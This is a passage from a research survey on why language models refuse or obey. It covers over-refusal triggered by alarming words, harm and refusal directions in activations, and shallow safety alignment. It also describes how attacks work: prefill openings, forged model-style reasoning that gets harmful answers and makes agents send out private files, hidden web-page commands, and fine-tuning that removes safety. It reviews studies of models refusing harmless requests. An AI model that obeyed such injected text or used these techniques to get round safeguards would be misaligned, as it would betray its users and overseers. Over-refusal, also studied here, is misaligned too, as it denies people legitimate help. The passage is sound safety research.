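As *PIShield* (2025) points out, tracing normally begins only after someone notices a bad reply. AttnTrace can partly avoid this by passing the three passages it ranks as most suspicious to a separate detector. DataSentinel, a detector for injected instructions, flagged every clean long document as malicious when given the whole text, but only 6% when given just those three passages. However, with only those passages, it missed up to 21% of successful attacks, depending on the attack type.

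### Why the model obeyed

Finding the responsible passage doesn't explain why it caused the bad output. The methods give high scores to both planted commands and planted falsehoods, although following a planted command is a different fault from relying on a false statement. Removing a passage also removes its wording, format and position together, as deleting a word does, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

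Dividing the text more finely helps only up to a point. Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored individual words instead of sentences and found that the scores were less accurate at predicting the effects of removing text. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once, and that words may interact more strongly than sentences do.

Wang, Geng and colleagues also tried AttnTrace on a real research paper that contained a hidden instruction to reviewers' language models. GPT-4o-mini wrote a review that strongly recommended acceptance, and AttnTrace found the instruction among 18,350 words in 36 seconds. The researchers don't report a review of the same paper without the instruction, so the model might have praised it anyway. Even if the praise had disappeared, they would need to test the instruction with different wording or under a different role tag to find out why the model followed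 it.

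## Experiments that separate wording from meaning

To separate wording from meaning, researchers need prompts in which one changes while the other stays the same. Deleting "kill" from "Which poison will kill this weed?" changes both. "How do I get rid of this weed?" asks for much the same thing in mild words. "What could I put in my neighbour's tea so that he never wakes up?" is also mildly worded, but the request is harmful. A model that relies on wording should answer both mildly worded questions, while a model that relies on meaning should answer both gardening questions and refuse the one about tea.

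### Replacing the alarming word

Models refuse few harmless prompts, so *EVOREFUSE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to search for ones they do refuse. GPT-4o rewrites a prompt in several ways, such as adding sensitive words or a more emotional tone, and checks that each version is still harmless. The program favours the versions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses most readily. That model refused 65% of the resulting 582 test prompts, compared with 13% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Eight other models refused between 12% and 74% of the new prompts.

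Wu and colleagues computed gradient scores for refused prompts and for hand-edited versions that the model answered. In a request for "a dangerous cake that could explode with flavor", the words "dangerous" and "explode" scored highest. When "bold" and "burst" replaced them, the model answered, and words such as "recipe" and "cake" scored high instead. Wu and colleagues conclude that over-refusal comes from shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a few striking words and neglects the context.

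Their main results show only three such pairs, and not every edit keeps the meaning. One changes "overpower someone with spiciness" to "impress someone with spiciness". They also collected the three highest-scoring tokens from every test prompt, and words such as "manipulate", "exploit" and "fraud" came up often. But the search had added sensitive words and kept the prompts that led to refusal, so this result is partly due to how the prompts were made and selected. The analysis also used a system prompt that encouraged refusals.

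Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested replacements on a much larger scale. They used eight open-weight models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters and about 250 harmless prompts per model from OR-Bench. In each prompt, they picked the word they expected to contribute most to refusal, replaced it with a milder synonym, and sampled ten replies. The refusal rate fell by 5 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word lowered it by only 1 to 5 points.

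But many of the synonyms changed the request. Two language models that did not help write the replacements judged whether the edited prompts kept the original request. One accepted only 33% of them and the other 53%. Among prompts that both accepted, refusal rates still fell by 5 to 20 points. This smaller effect is the best evidence here that wording affects refusal even when the request stays the same.

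The same kind of replacement lowered refusal of harmful prompts by 8 to 23 points overall, but by only 1 to 10 points among prompts where both judges accepted the edit. For about a quarter of the harmful prompts, Zhang and colleagues could find no synonym without a harmful association. In those prompts, the alarming word also expresses what the user wants.

### Adding a word

Zhang and colleagues also inserted one of 99 harm-related words into 321 harmful prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused at most 80% of the time. The refusal rate rose by 32 percentage points when the word came at the start, 18 in the middle and 30 at the end. On 130 prompts given to all eight models, a word at the end raised refusal by 10 points in the smallest model and 49 in the largest. They compared each result with the unmodified prompt, so some of the increase could come from adding any stray word.

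Another experiment controlled for this by adding one word to each of 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. The word was either neutral or one of ten with a strong predicted effect, mostly sexual terms and slurs. The refusal rate was 37 points higher with the high-effect words than with the neutral ones. In 98.6% of the refusals, though, the model treated the added word as part of the request. Refusal is a fairly reasonable response to a request for a bedtime story with "pornographic" added at the end. The experiment therefore shows that one word can change how the model interprets a request, not that the model refuses regardless of meaning.

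Words that name a literary or playful style had the opposite effect. They lowered refusal by 19 points on harmful prompts and 30 points on harmless ones, and the model wrote its answer in the named style. The researchers also tested 24 words of six types that they expected to reassure the model, including some that suggested education or professional work, but none of the six types reliably lowered refusal.

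To find out how much these effects depend on the word itself, Zhang and colleagues crossed 96 prompts with 24 pairs of a harm word and a neutral word. They recorded the activations just before the reply and split the differences into four parts:

D_pw = μ + A_p + B_w + I_pw

Here D_pw is the difference that harm word w makes in prompt p compared with its neutral partner. The term μ is common to all prompts and words, A_p depends on the prompt, B_w on the word, and I_pw on the particular combination. At one of the two token positions examined, μ made up 30% of the total squared size, A_p 32%, B_w 15% and I_pw 23%, so the prompt mattered about twice as much as the choice of harm word.

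Adding the common direction μ to the activations raised refusal in all eight models, and subtracting it lowered refusal. Zhang and colleagues then used the direction to score 71,583 words by how far each one shifted the activations of Qwen3.5-4B. For 40 test words in new prompts, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the words' effect on refusal. The correlations for the other seven models were 0.54 to 0.96. But the scores depended heavily on the prompts used to calculate them. Scores based on harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with scores based on harmless prompts that it answered. So even for a single model, there is no fixed list of words that raise refusal in every context.

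### Where the cues might come from

Wei Zhao, Zhe Li and Jun Sun argued in *Causality Analysis for Evaluating the Security of Large Language Models* (2023) that safety training overfits models to harmful prompts, so that unusual ones can get past it. Such training can also make a model refuse safe prompts. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a safety dataset alone, it refused 47% of safe XSTest prompts, up from 11%. When they added harmless prompts from their search to the training data, the rate was 6%, and the model still refused every request in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts.

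Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, suggest that models learn to refuse the harmless parts of harmful training examples. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep the rest. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from the cabinet legally. GPT-4o then rewrote the sanitised requests in three steps, each further from the original.

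One version of Llama 3 seldom refused any request, and it refused 4% of the sanitised ones. After fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with answers, it refused 71% of the sanitised requests. Its refusal rates on the three sets of rewrites after training were 71%, 64% and 45%. Llama 2, trained by a slightly different method, refused 67% of the sanitised requests and 32% of the most distant rewrites.

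This pattern fits the explanation, but the distant rewrites are also shorter and vaguer, and Llama 2 already refused them less often before the training (3%, compared with 22% of the sanitised requests). In another experiment, the Llama 3 version refused 96% of school arithmetic problems after training with ordinary instructions as its harmless examples, but only 1% when the harmless examples were 248 requests derived from the sanitised ones. The choice of harmless examples clearly matters. However, arithmetic problems hardly resemble requests for burglary, so the 96% is hard to explain by similarity to harmful requests, and that model seems to have learned to refuse almost everything.

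Xue and colleagues also compared activations in a Llama 2 model that they had fine-tuned only on refusals. The harmless questions it refused were closer to their most similar sanitised requests than the harmless questions it answered were. They measured closeness as cosine similarity at the last token, averaged over the layers from the fifteenth onwards. By then, the activations may already contain the coming refusal, and the model also refused about 95% of the sanitised requests. The refused questions might therefore look similar to those requests only because the model was about to refuse both. Activations recorded before the fine-tuning would be a better test.

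### Crossing harm with alarming words

None of these experiments compares the effect of wording with the effect of harm. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tried to do so with four groups of 120 prompts, fixing the list of alarming words and the harm labels before looking at the results. The list covered eight categories, including weapons, drugs and fraud. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B were:

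| Prompts | Source | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with a listed word | AdvBench | 100% |
| Harmful, without a listed word | AdvBench | 100% |
| Harmless but alarming | XSTest | 59% |
| Harmless and plain | Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions | 8% |

Kwon summarised them with a logistic regression:

log-odds of refusal = b + 5.12 · harm + 2.20 · wording

Each variable is 1 if the property is present and 0 if absent. According to this equation, harm multiplies the odds of refusal by e^5.12, or about 167, while alarming wording multiplies them by e^2.20, or about 9. The weights aren't shares of the refusals, so they don't show that harm accounts for 5.12/7.32, or 70%, of them.

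The weight of 5.12 also depends on how strongly the regression penalises large weights. The model refused all 240 harmful prompts, so without a penalty the weight on harm would be infinite. Fitting the published percentages with the default penalty in scikit-learn, the software Kwon used, gives almost exactly the published weights, but a penalty ten times weaker gives about 7.5 and 2.8. The refusal rates are a better summary because they don't depend on the penalty.

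The sources of the prompts also affect both weights. Kwon points out that the wording weight is an upper bound because it also picks up other differences between XSTest and Alpaca. The harm weight has the same weakness, since every harmful prompt came from AdvBench and every harmless one came from elsewhere. "Alarming" also means something different in the two halves of the table. Only 54 safe XSTest prompts contained a listed word, which was too few to fill the group, so Kwon counted all of XSTest's safe prompts as alarming.

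Kwon relies mainly on the comparison within AdvBench, where refusal was 100% with or without a listed word. But the two groups contain different requests, not edited versions of the same ones, and some of the supposedly mild requests still sound alarming, such as one asking how best to "destroy" a boss's car. Refusal was also already 100% without the listed words, so their presence could not raise it.

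A repeat with SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less often, avoided this ceiling. The model refused 66% of harmful prompts with a listed word, 59% of those without one and 12% of the alarming but harmless prompts. Kwon treats the seven-point difference as a small but real effect of wording, but with 120 prompts per group the margin of error is about 12 points, so it could be chance. The gap between 59% and 12% is far too large to be chance. If refusal depended on alarming words alone, the model should have refused the harmless prompts more often than the harmful ones without a listed word.

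XSTest allows a comparison within one dataset because it contains both safe prompts and unsafe prompts that closely resemble them. Zhang and colleagues found that "kill" was the most influential word in both sets. Yet their direction scored a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one 94% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the model. Although they had built the direction entirely from differences between words, it responded to the context of "kill".

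### When the reply has already begun

Failures to refuse don't have to depend on the request. The rest of Kwon's study concerns the prefill attack, in which an attacker starts the model's reply with an affirmative phrase and lets the model continue. This reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The attack leaves the request's words and meaning unchanged, and it can't change the request's activations because information never flows backwards from the reply. A probe for harm gave an average score of 0.975 to the requests that the model now answered, compared with 0.055 for harmless ones.

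A weaker opening phrase led to 41 refusals and 29 answers on 70 harmful requests, which let Kwon compare the two groups. The number of alarming words predicted refusal only slightly better than chance. In a random pair of one refused and one answered request, the refused one had the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, with 72% at the best layer. This suggests that refusal depends more on meaning than on wording, but the sample is small, and the refused requests might have differed in topic or seriousness.

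Kwon then tested why the full attack works. Blocking attention from the early reply tokens to the forced opening raised refusal from 3% to 24%, while blocking an equal amount of attention to other tokens resulted in 1% refusal. In a version of the model without safety training, which had no trained refusals to suppress, the same block reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, and the control left it at 64%. The opening therefore seems to work mostly as ordinary text for the model to continue, even when the model has represented the request as harmful.

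### Grammatical patterns

Wording includes sentence structure as well as vocabulary. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied whether models associate a subject area with a grammatical pattern, meaning a sequence of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If most training questions about geography have the same pattern, a model might treat the pattern itself as a sign that it should name a place.

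They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2 on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia, using a different sentence pattern for each subject area. They then varied the test sentences in several ways. Synonyms keep the grammar and the meaning, antonyms keep the grammar but reverse the meaning, and random words of the same parts of speech keep only the grammar. Paraphrases keep the meaning but change the grammar. A model that relies on meaning should do well with synonyms and paraphrases and badly with antonyms. The next table gives the range of accuracy across the three instruction-tuned models:

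| Test sentence | Pattern from the same subject area | Pattern from another subject area |
|---|---|---|
| Training wording | 0.92–0.94 | 0.40–0.51 |
| Synonyms | 0.91–0.93 | 0.40–0.43 |
| Antonyms | 0.90–0.93 | 0.41–0.56 |
| Nonsense | 0.13–0.24 | 0.24–0.27 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53–0.84 | 0.44–0.63 |

Reversing a sentence's meaning had almost no effect on accuracy, while using a sentence pattern from another subject roughly halved it, so the models had learned to use the form of the sentence. But nonsense with the right grammar nearly always failed to produce the expected answer, so the sequence of parts of speech wasn't enough by itself. The training task also encouraged the models to rely on form, because every sentence said only that two things were related, and its form was one of the few clues to whether the answer should be, say, a country or a genre.

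The evidence for models that Shaib and colleagues did not train is much weaker. When they replaced words in the instruction with synonyms on a task of labelling the sentiment of tweets, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 0.69 for patterns from the same subject area and 0.36 for others. Shaib and colleagues call these results speculative because nobody outside OpenAI knows GPT-4o's training data. A bigger problem is that they counted a pattern as belonging to the same subject area if the model had answered correctly with it, and to a different one if it had not. Any model sensitive to phrasing would probably do better on small variations of instructions that had worked than on variations of those that had failed.

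They also tested refusal by attaching standard task instructions from the training data to 1,000 harmful requests. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused 40% of the requests when nothing was added and 2.5% when an instruction from a reasoning task came first. When synonyms replaced words in that instruction, it refused 36%. Since synonyms preserve the grammar, the drop to 2.5% must depend mainly on the exact words. Instructions from mathematics tasks raised refusal in eight of ten conditions, although the summary row of the results table marks the changes as decreases. The attack works in some conditions, but these results don't show that grammar is the reason.

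### Why saliency maps and factorial experiments can disagree

A saliency map scores the tokens in one prompt, while a factorial experiment such as Kwon's varies two or more properties across many prompts. The two methods can give different results for the same model even if both are accurate. In Kwon's equation with b = −1.9, which roughly reproduces the refusal rates of Qwen2.5-1.5B, alarming words raise the probability of refusal from 13% to 57% for a harmless request, but only from 96% to nearly 100% for a harmful one. A map of "Which poison will kill this weed?" would correctly highlight "poison" and "kill", because the request contains no harm to explain the refusal. Across all four combinations of harm and alarming wording, harm would still have the larger effect.

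Wu and colleagues drew their maps only for harmless prompts. Because harm doesn't vary in that sample, the maps can't show how strongly refusal depends on harm. They would have needed harmful prompts too to claim that the model relies on words *instead of* meaning.

As with deletion, a high score doesn't show whether the model reacted to the word itself or misread the whole sentence. Some maps may also miss an important word. Zhang and colleagues found that harm words in Qwen3.5-4B received no more attention than their neutral partners, even though they increased refusal.

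Factorial experiments have the opposite weakness, since they measure averages over categories that someone has to define. The gardener can't tell from Kwon's results whether "kill" or "poison" caused one particular refusal. Editing matched requests would combine the two approaches. Suppose we replace "kill" with "get rid of" in a question about a weed and in one about a neighbour. If the model reacts to the word itself, the log-odds of refusal should fall by about the same amount in both. If it reacts to what the user wants, it should be almost as likely to refuse the question about the neighbour as before.

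## Experiments on chat templates and role labels

A chat template puts the same tokens around every question, including a gardener's "Which poison will kill this weed?", so these tokens can't by themselves explain why a model refuses one question and answers another. But the model may form its refusal at these tokens, and the role tags among them should determine whose instructions count. Researchers have tested both ideas by changing the template and by reading or altering the activations at particular positions.

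### Harm at the end of the request, refusal after it

Zhao and colleagues removed the post-instruction tokens from harmful AdvBench requests. Refusal rates fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2-chat-7B, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3-8B and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2-7B. The prompts still contained the whole request, so the missing tokens must contribute to refusal somehow. But removing them also produces a format that rarely appeared in training and doesn't mark the end of the user's message. A model might continue that message, which wouldn't count as a refusal.

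The activations provide better evidence. Zhao and colleagues compared two positions, the last token of the request and the last post-instruction token. At each one, they averaged the activations over refused harmful requests and over answered harmless requests, then scored other requests by

s = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_answered harmless)

where h is the request's activation, each μ is one of the two averages, and cos measures how closely two directions agree. A positive s means that the request looks more like a refused harmful one.

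The model's mistakes help distinguish harm from refusal, because the two don't coincide in these cases. For harmless requests that the model refused, s was on average negative at the end of the request and positive at the last post-instruction token. Harmful requests that the model answered showed the opposite pattern. The activations at the first position therefore seem to reflect whether the request is harmful, and those at the second whether the model will refuse. The second result is unsurprising, since the model computes the first word of its reply at that position.

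Subtracting one average from the other gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. Adding either direction to the activations of harmless requests can make a model refuse them. In Llama-3-8B, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, each added at its most effective layer. The harmfulness direction had much less effect in the other two models.

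Both directions can cause refusals, so this experiment can't show that they represent different things. The reply-inversion test, described earlier, distinguishes them by making "Certainly" the right answer for a harmful request and "No" the right answer for a harmless one. With harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer, but adding the refusal direction didn't tend to. With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't.

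This is good evidence that the two directions have different effects, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement of harm. If that direction mainly makes the model open with a negative word, adding it will favour "No" directly, which could hide a shift towards judging the request harmful. Subtracting it from harmless requests did tend to produce "Certainly", as we would expect if it mainly controls negative openings. Using two neutral letters as the answers would avoid this problem.

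Models sometimes answer requests that they internally represent as harmful, but how often this happens varies by model. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that flags a request when its score at the last request token, averaged over layers, is positive. Among harmful requests that the models had answered, it flagged 93.9% for Llama-2 but only 59.3% for Llama-3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. It flagged between 41.6% and 75% of jailbreaks that reword a request persuasively. By this measure, the request looked harmless in many failures even before the post-instruction tokens, though the detector may miss harm that the model represents in some other way. Zhao and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof, which seems about right.

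### Harm registered during the reply

A model might still register the harm once it starts writing. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, looked for harmfulness and refusal directions in the first 32 tokens of the reply. They computed the first by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, and the second by comparing refusals with harmful replies. They then examined successful jailbreaks of three kinds. DAN gives the model a persona, PAIR uses a second model to reword the request, and CodeAttack disguises the request as a programming task. The results for Llama-3.1-8B at layer 27 were:

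| Attack | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Weak |

Chua and colleagues conclude that the model detects harmful content while writing it, but too late to change its reply. The PAIR result doesn't fit their summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction before the reply, because the signal was present and the model complied anyway. They also measured each attack's reply at the token where its signal peaked, which makes a strong signal easier to find. The separation between the four directions also depends on the layer, and at layer 12 they were hard to tell apart.

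They then trained models to activate both directions on harmful requests, using the loss

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refuse)

Here p_harm is the cosine between the activation at the last request token and the harmfulness direction, p_refuse is the cosine between the activation at the last post-instruction token and the refusal direction, and m is the level both should reach. They applied a similar loss to the reply tokens and penalised either signal on harmless requests. They also trained the model on written refusals and added a term that keeps its replies to harmless requests close to the original model's.

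The average success rate across four attacks fell from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Refusal of safe XSTest prompts also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% in Qwen. CodeAttack's success rate in Llama fell only from 35% to 29%. Chua and colleagues attribute this smaller drop to the attack leaving almost no harm signal for the training to strengthen.

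These results don't quite show that jailbreaks had exploited a missing link between harm and refusal. The loss adds two separate penalties, so training can reduce it by strengthening each signal independently. The two directions became more alike in the trained layers, but that may not be why the attacks failed. Ordinary training on the same requests reduced average attack success in Llama to 15.7% while raising XSTest refusals to 23.9%. It lacked the term that protects replies to harmless requests, which could explain the difference in over-refusal. Applying the loss only to the prompt or only to the reply lowered attack success about as much as applying it to both, so the reply signal was not essential for resisting these attacks.

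### The first few tokens of the reply

Why would recognising harm during the reply come too late? Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens a model writes. The probability of a harmful reply to a request x is

P(reply | x) = P(first token | x) · P(rest | x, first token)

Training can bring this product close to zero by reducing only the first factor, the probability of the first token. But once that token is in place, the rest of the harmful reply is as likely as it was before training.

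Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models, which had no safety training. They gave each pair of models harmful requests followed by harmful replies, and measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at each token of the reply. The divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. Some of this difference might appear after any training, because later words in a reply are easier to predict from the earlier ones.

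Another experiment shows that a model could become safe by learning only how to begin its replies. When Qi and colleagues made the base models start with "I apologize, but I cannot", harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text that people who open this way seldom go on to help.

Supplying the start of a harmful reply has the opposite effect. In Kwon's prefill study, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful reply 42.1% of the time with five tokens supplied and 57.0% with forty, but the rate barely rose after the first ten or twenty. Even with forty tokens supplied, the judge didn't count 43% of replies as harmful. Either safety training has some effect later in the reply, or many of these replies were too poor in quality to count as harmful.

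Fine-tuning can undo safety training in a similar way. After six training steps on 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. When Qi and colleagues penalised changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to later tokens, the rate after full fine-tuning was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty.

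They also tried to make the safety training deeper by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on replies that begin with up to 100 tokens of harmful content and then turn into a refusal. The rate of harmful replies after a five-token harmful opening fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, but this test is close to what the training taught directly. The fall from 65.6% to 19.0% for adversarial suffixes on AdvBench is more informative because the training examples didn't rely on suffixes. However, the main comparison is with the original model, so the extra safety training might have helped even without replies that begin harmfully and then refuse.

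Later papers mostly accept the finding and try to explain it. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes it to training signals that are strong on a reply's early tokens and weaker on later ones. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result. Roughly, a base model already tends to continue a reply as it began, so training has little to correct in the later tokens.

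The depth also seems to depend on the format of the training replies. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to write an assessment of the conversation, then a decision, then its response. Training affected the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and the effect gradually disappeared afterwards. If safety training acts wherever a model makes its decision, an attacker may do better to target the reasoning in models that reason before replying.

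### Recognising who is speaking

A reasoning model's template has a separate role tag for the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues argue that models identify this role and others mainly by how the text reads. They trained a probe on the same 250 web passages under each of five role tags. For any token, the probe estimates the probability of each role.

They applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The model's reasoning scored 85% as "own reasoning" with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was under user tags. In a larger test, they took user messages from 200 real conversations and placed them under tool tags, as in a prompt injection:

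| Model | "User" score under user tags | "User" score under tool tags | "Tool" score under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that style overrides the tag. This fits most of these results, but percentages close to 100 can obscure large changes in the odds. In Mohammadi's flight questions, the odds that the text belongs to the user fell by a factor of about 47 in gpt-oss-20b, from about 332:1 to about 7:1, but by a factor of only 1.3 to 2 in the other three models. These odds are rough because they come from averaged scores, but the tag clearly had some effect in gpt-oss-20b, the model used for most of the other experiments.

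For the system role, position mattered more than style. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of a conversation scored close to 100% as "system", while a correctly tagged system prompt placed 100 tokens in scored 5%. This could help explain why models often fail to give system instructions priority. In 160 conflicts between a system and a user instruction, Ye and colleagues used the ratio of the "system" and "user" scores to predict whether the model would follow the user's instruction. Given one conflict where the model did and one where it didn't, the prediction ranked the two correctly 74% of the time, compared with 59% for a prediction based on length.

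### Imitating the model's reasoning

If models identify their own reasoning by its style, an outsider should be able to imitate it. Ye and colleagues tested this by adding text that reads like a model's reasoning and concludes that the request is allowed. On 313 harmful requests, six OpenAI models gave harmful answers at most 4% of the time without this text. With it, the three GPT-5 models gave harmful answers 17% to 52% of the time, and o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models did so more than 80% of the time.

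They also asked agents to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to send out a private file. The command alone succeeded 0% to 2% of the time, except in gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Adding forged reasoning to the page raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

The quality of the argument made little difference. Absurd justifications, such as the user wearing a green shirt, worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. But when another model rewrote the forged reasoning in ordinary language, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. These results fit role confusion well, since a model might accept an absurd conclusion that it mistook for its own but would be more likely to question one from a user.

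However, the rewriting may have changed more than the style. The instructions were to keep the content but avoid unusual syntax, repetition and terminology. Repetition can add emphasis, and a rule stated in the terms used in safety training might persuade a model regardless of who seems to have written it. Ye and colleagues also changed the features separately. Success fell to 26% when they changed only the sentence structure, 42% when they replaced characteristic phrases, and 58% when they changed the pronouns. Terminology is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

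The exact numbers in that comparison are less certain. Ye and colleagues attribute them to gpt-oss-20b, but the starting rate of 61% matches the average for all six models, and gpt-oss-20b exceeded 80% in the main test. Another useful test would use text that has the style of reasoning but gives no reason to comply. If that also worked, the style alone would be enough.

### Does the probe measure what the model uses?

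Ye and colleagues found that the probe's scores predict whether an attack will succeed. In 626 attempts with forged reasoning on gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest "own reasoning" scores to 90% in the group with the highest. But half of these attempts used the rewritten versions, which had lower scores and lower success rates, so much of the trend could come from the difference between original and rewritten text.

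Their agent experiment avoids this problem by keeping the harmful command the same. They placed it in 212 different frames, some of which claimed that it came from the user or a tool, and measured the "user" score of the command's own tokens. Over 1,000 trials, success rose from 2% in the lowest-scoring group to 70% in the highest. To check that this wasn't just due to what the frames claimed, they fitted the equation

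log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01u + 0.84 · user − 0.64 · tool

where u is the score on a scale from 0 to 1, and "user" and "tool" are each 1 if the frame claims that role and 0 otherwise. Raising u by 0.1 multiplies the odds of success by e^0.601, or about 1.8, even when the claimed role stays the same.

A probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses what the probe measures. Suppose that a tag changes two quantities in the activations, a and b, by the same amount. A probe that measures a will be as accurate as one that measures b, but the model's behaviour might depend only on b. If user-like wording changes a alone, the first probe will indicate role confusion that has no effect on the model's behaviour. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) shows that this concern is realistic. Probes in three models predicted with 93% to 97% balanced accuracy whether the model would follow the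 system or the user instruction when the two conflicted, but equally accurate probes used different directions in the activations.

The link between the "user" score and attack success makes it less likely that Ye and colleagues' probe measures something irrelevant. But a frame that imitates a chat format could raise the score and separately make the model more obedient. Ye and colleagues' interventions changed only the text. A more direct test would leave the text unchanged and subtract the "user" direction from the activations at the command. If the agent then stopped obeying, the case for role confusion would be much stronger.

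In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested an adapted version of the probe on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B, using 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless prompts for each model. They used the "system" score rather than the "user" score. Successful injections scored higher than harmless prompts in 82% of random pairs for Qwen and 80% for Gemma, compared with 63% and 76% for unsuccessful injections. This supports a link between apparent role and success in models that Ye and colleagues didn't study. But a measure of how far attention shifts away from the user's task was better at distinguishing successful injections from harmless prompts, at 95% and 89%, so apparent role may not be the internal signal most closely tied to success.

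The probing evidence also covers fewer models than the attack results. Ye and colleagues probed four open-weight models and measured the relation between probe scores and attack success only in gpt-oss-20b. They queried o4-mini, the GPT-5 models, GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2 and Minimax-M2 but did not probe them. Forged reasoning worked on all of these, but the replies can't show how the models represented the text.

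### Recognising the role but obeying anyway

A model might recognise that a command comes from a web page and still follow it, because training didn't teach it firmly enough to ignore such commands. Better role recognition wouldn't fix this failure. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) found signs that models detect conflicts between system and user instructions internally but don't resolve them consistently. Steering along directions derived from social cues, such as authority or consensus, made the models follow instructions more, regardless of who gave them.

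Agents can also fail to guard against risks they recognise. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B. In 47% of the 634 turns where a probe had correctly detected an injection, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took an action that didn't guard against it. It didn't necessarily obey the injection in all of those turns.

*Silent Arbitration* (2026) reports a similar gap for conflicts between two instructions of equal authority. Models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of replies when asked about it directly, but in only 22% when given ordinary tasks. This is weaker evidence about roles, since neither instruction outranked the other, and a model can detect a conflict without mentioning it.

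Ye and colleagues' agent trials count against this explanation for gpt-oss-20b, provided that the probe measures role recognition. If the model often recognised tool text and obeyed it anyway, commands with low "user" scores should have succeeded fairly often, but those in the lowest-scoring group succeeded only 2% of the time. The two explanations are harder to separate for the other models, because a model would send the file whether it mistook the web page's text for user text or recognised it as tool text and obeyed it anyway.

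## Statistical studies of large sets of attacks

Most of the experiments described so far start with a prompt and change part of it. Researchers can also collect thousands of attacks, run them on several models, describe each attempt by a set of features, and test which features predict success. A feature may be something a person can see in the prompt, such as whether it gives the model a persona, or a set of numbers taken from the model's activations. Unlike a factorial experiment, which fixes the combinations of features in advance, this approach is limited to the combinations found in the collected attacks.

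### Predictors of success

The simplest analysis is a logistic regression, like the one Kwon used for refusal, that models the log-odds of an attack's success as a weighted sum of features. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) fits one to 1,917 runs of coding agents in repositories that contained malicious text. When the user's request was terse and indirect, the odds of a successful attack were 0.71 times those for the baseline wording (95% interval 0.51 to 0.98). The paper warns against treating the regression as a causal analysis.

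Comparisons between attack techniques can mislead, partly because attackers don't choose their methods at random. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), people tried to jailbreak a model on nine tasks, and attempts on one task succeeded 48% of the time. This skewed the comparison, because any technique that people tried more often on that task would look more effective than it was.

Attempts that share a prompt also tend to succeed or fail together. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) allows for this by giving each prompt its own adjustment to the log-odds. The adjustments had a standard deviation of 1.92, so a prompt one standard deviation above average had about 6.8 (e^1.92) times the odds of success of an average prompt with the same recorded features. The recorded features evidently left out much of what made a prompt work. According to *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*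 (2025), only about 5% of the jailbreak papers it reviewed use statistical tests to check how success rates vary with the prompt.

Even a large set of attacks may contain few successes, and a small one almost none. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.461 between attack success and a measure of how far a prompt reroutes the model's internal computation. But only 4 of the 30 prompts succeeded, so one different outcome could change the correlation considerably.

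### Predicting success from activations

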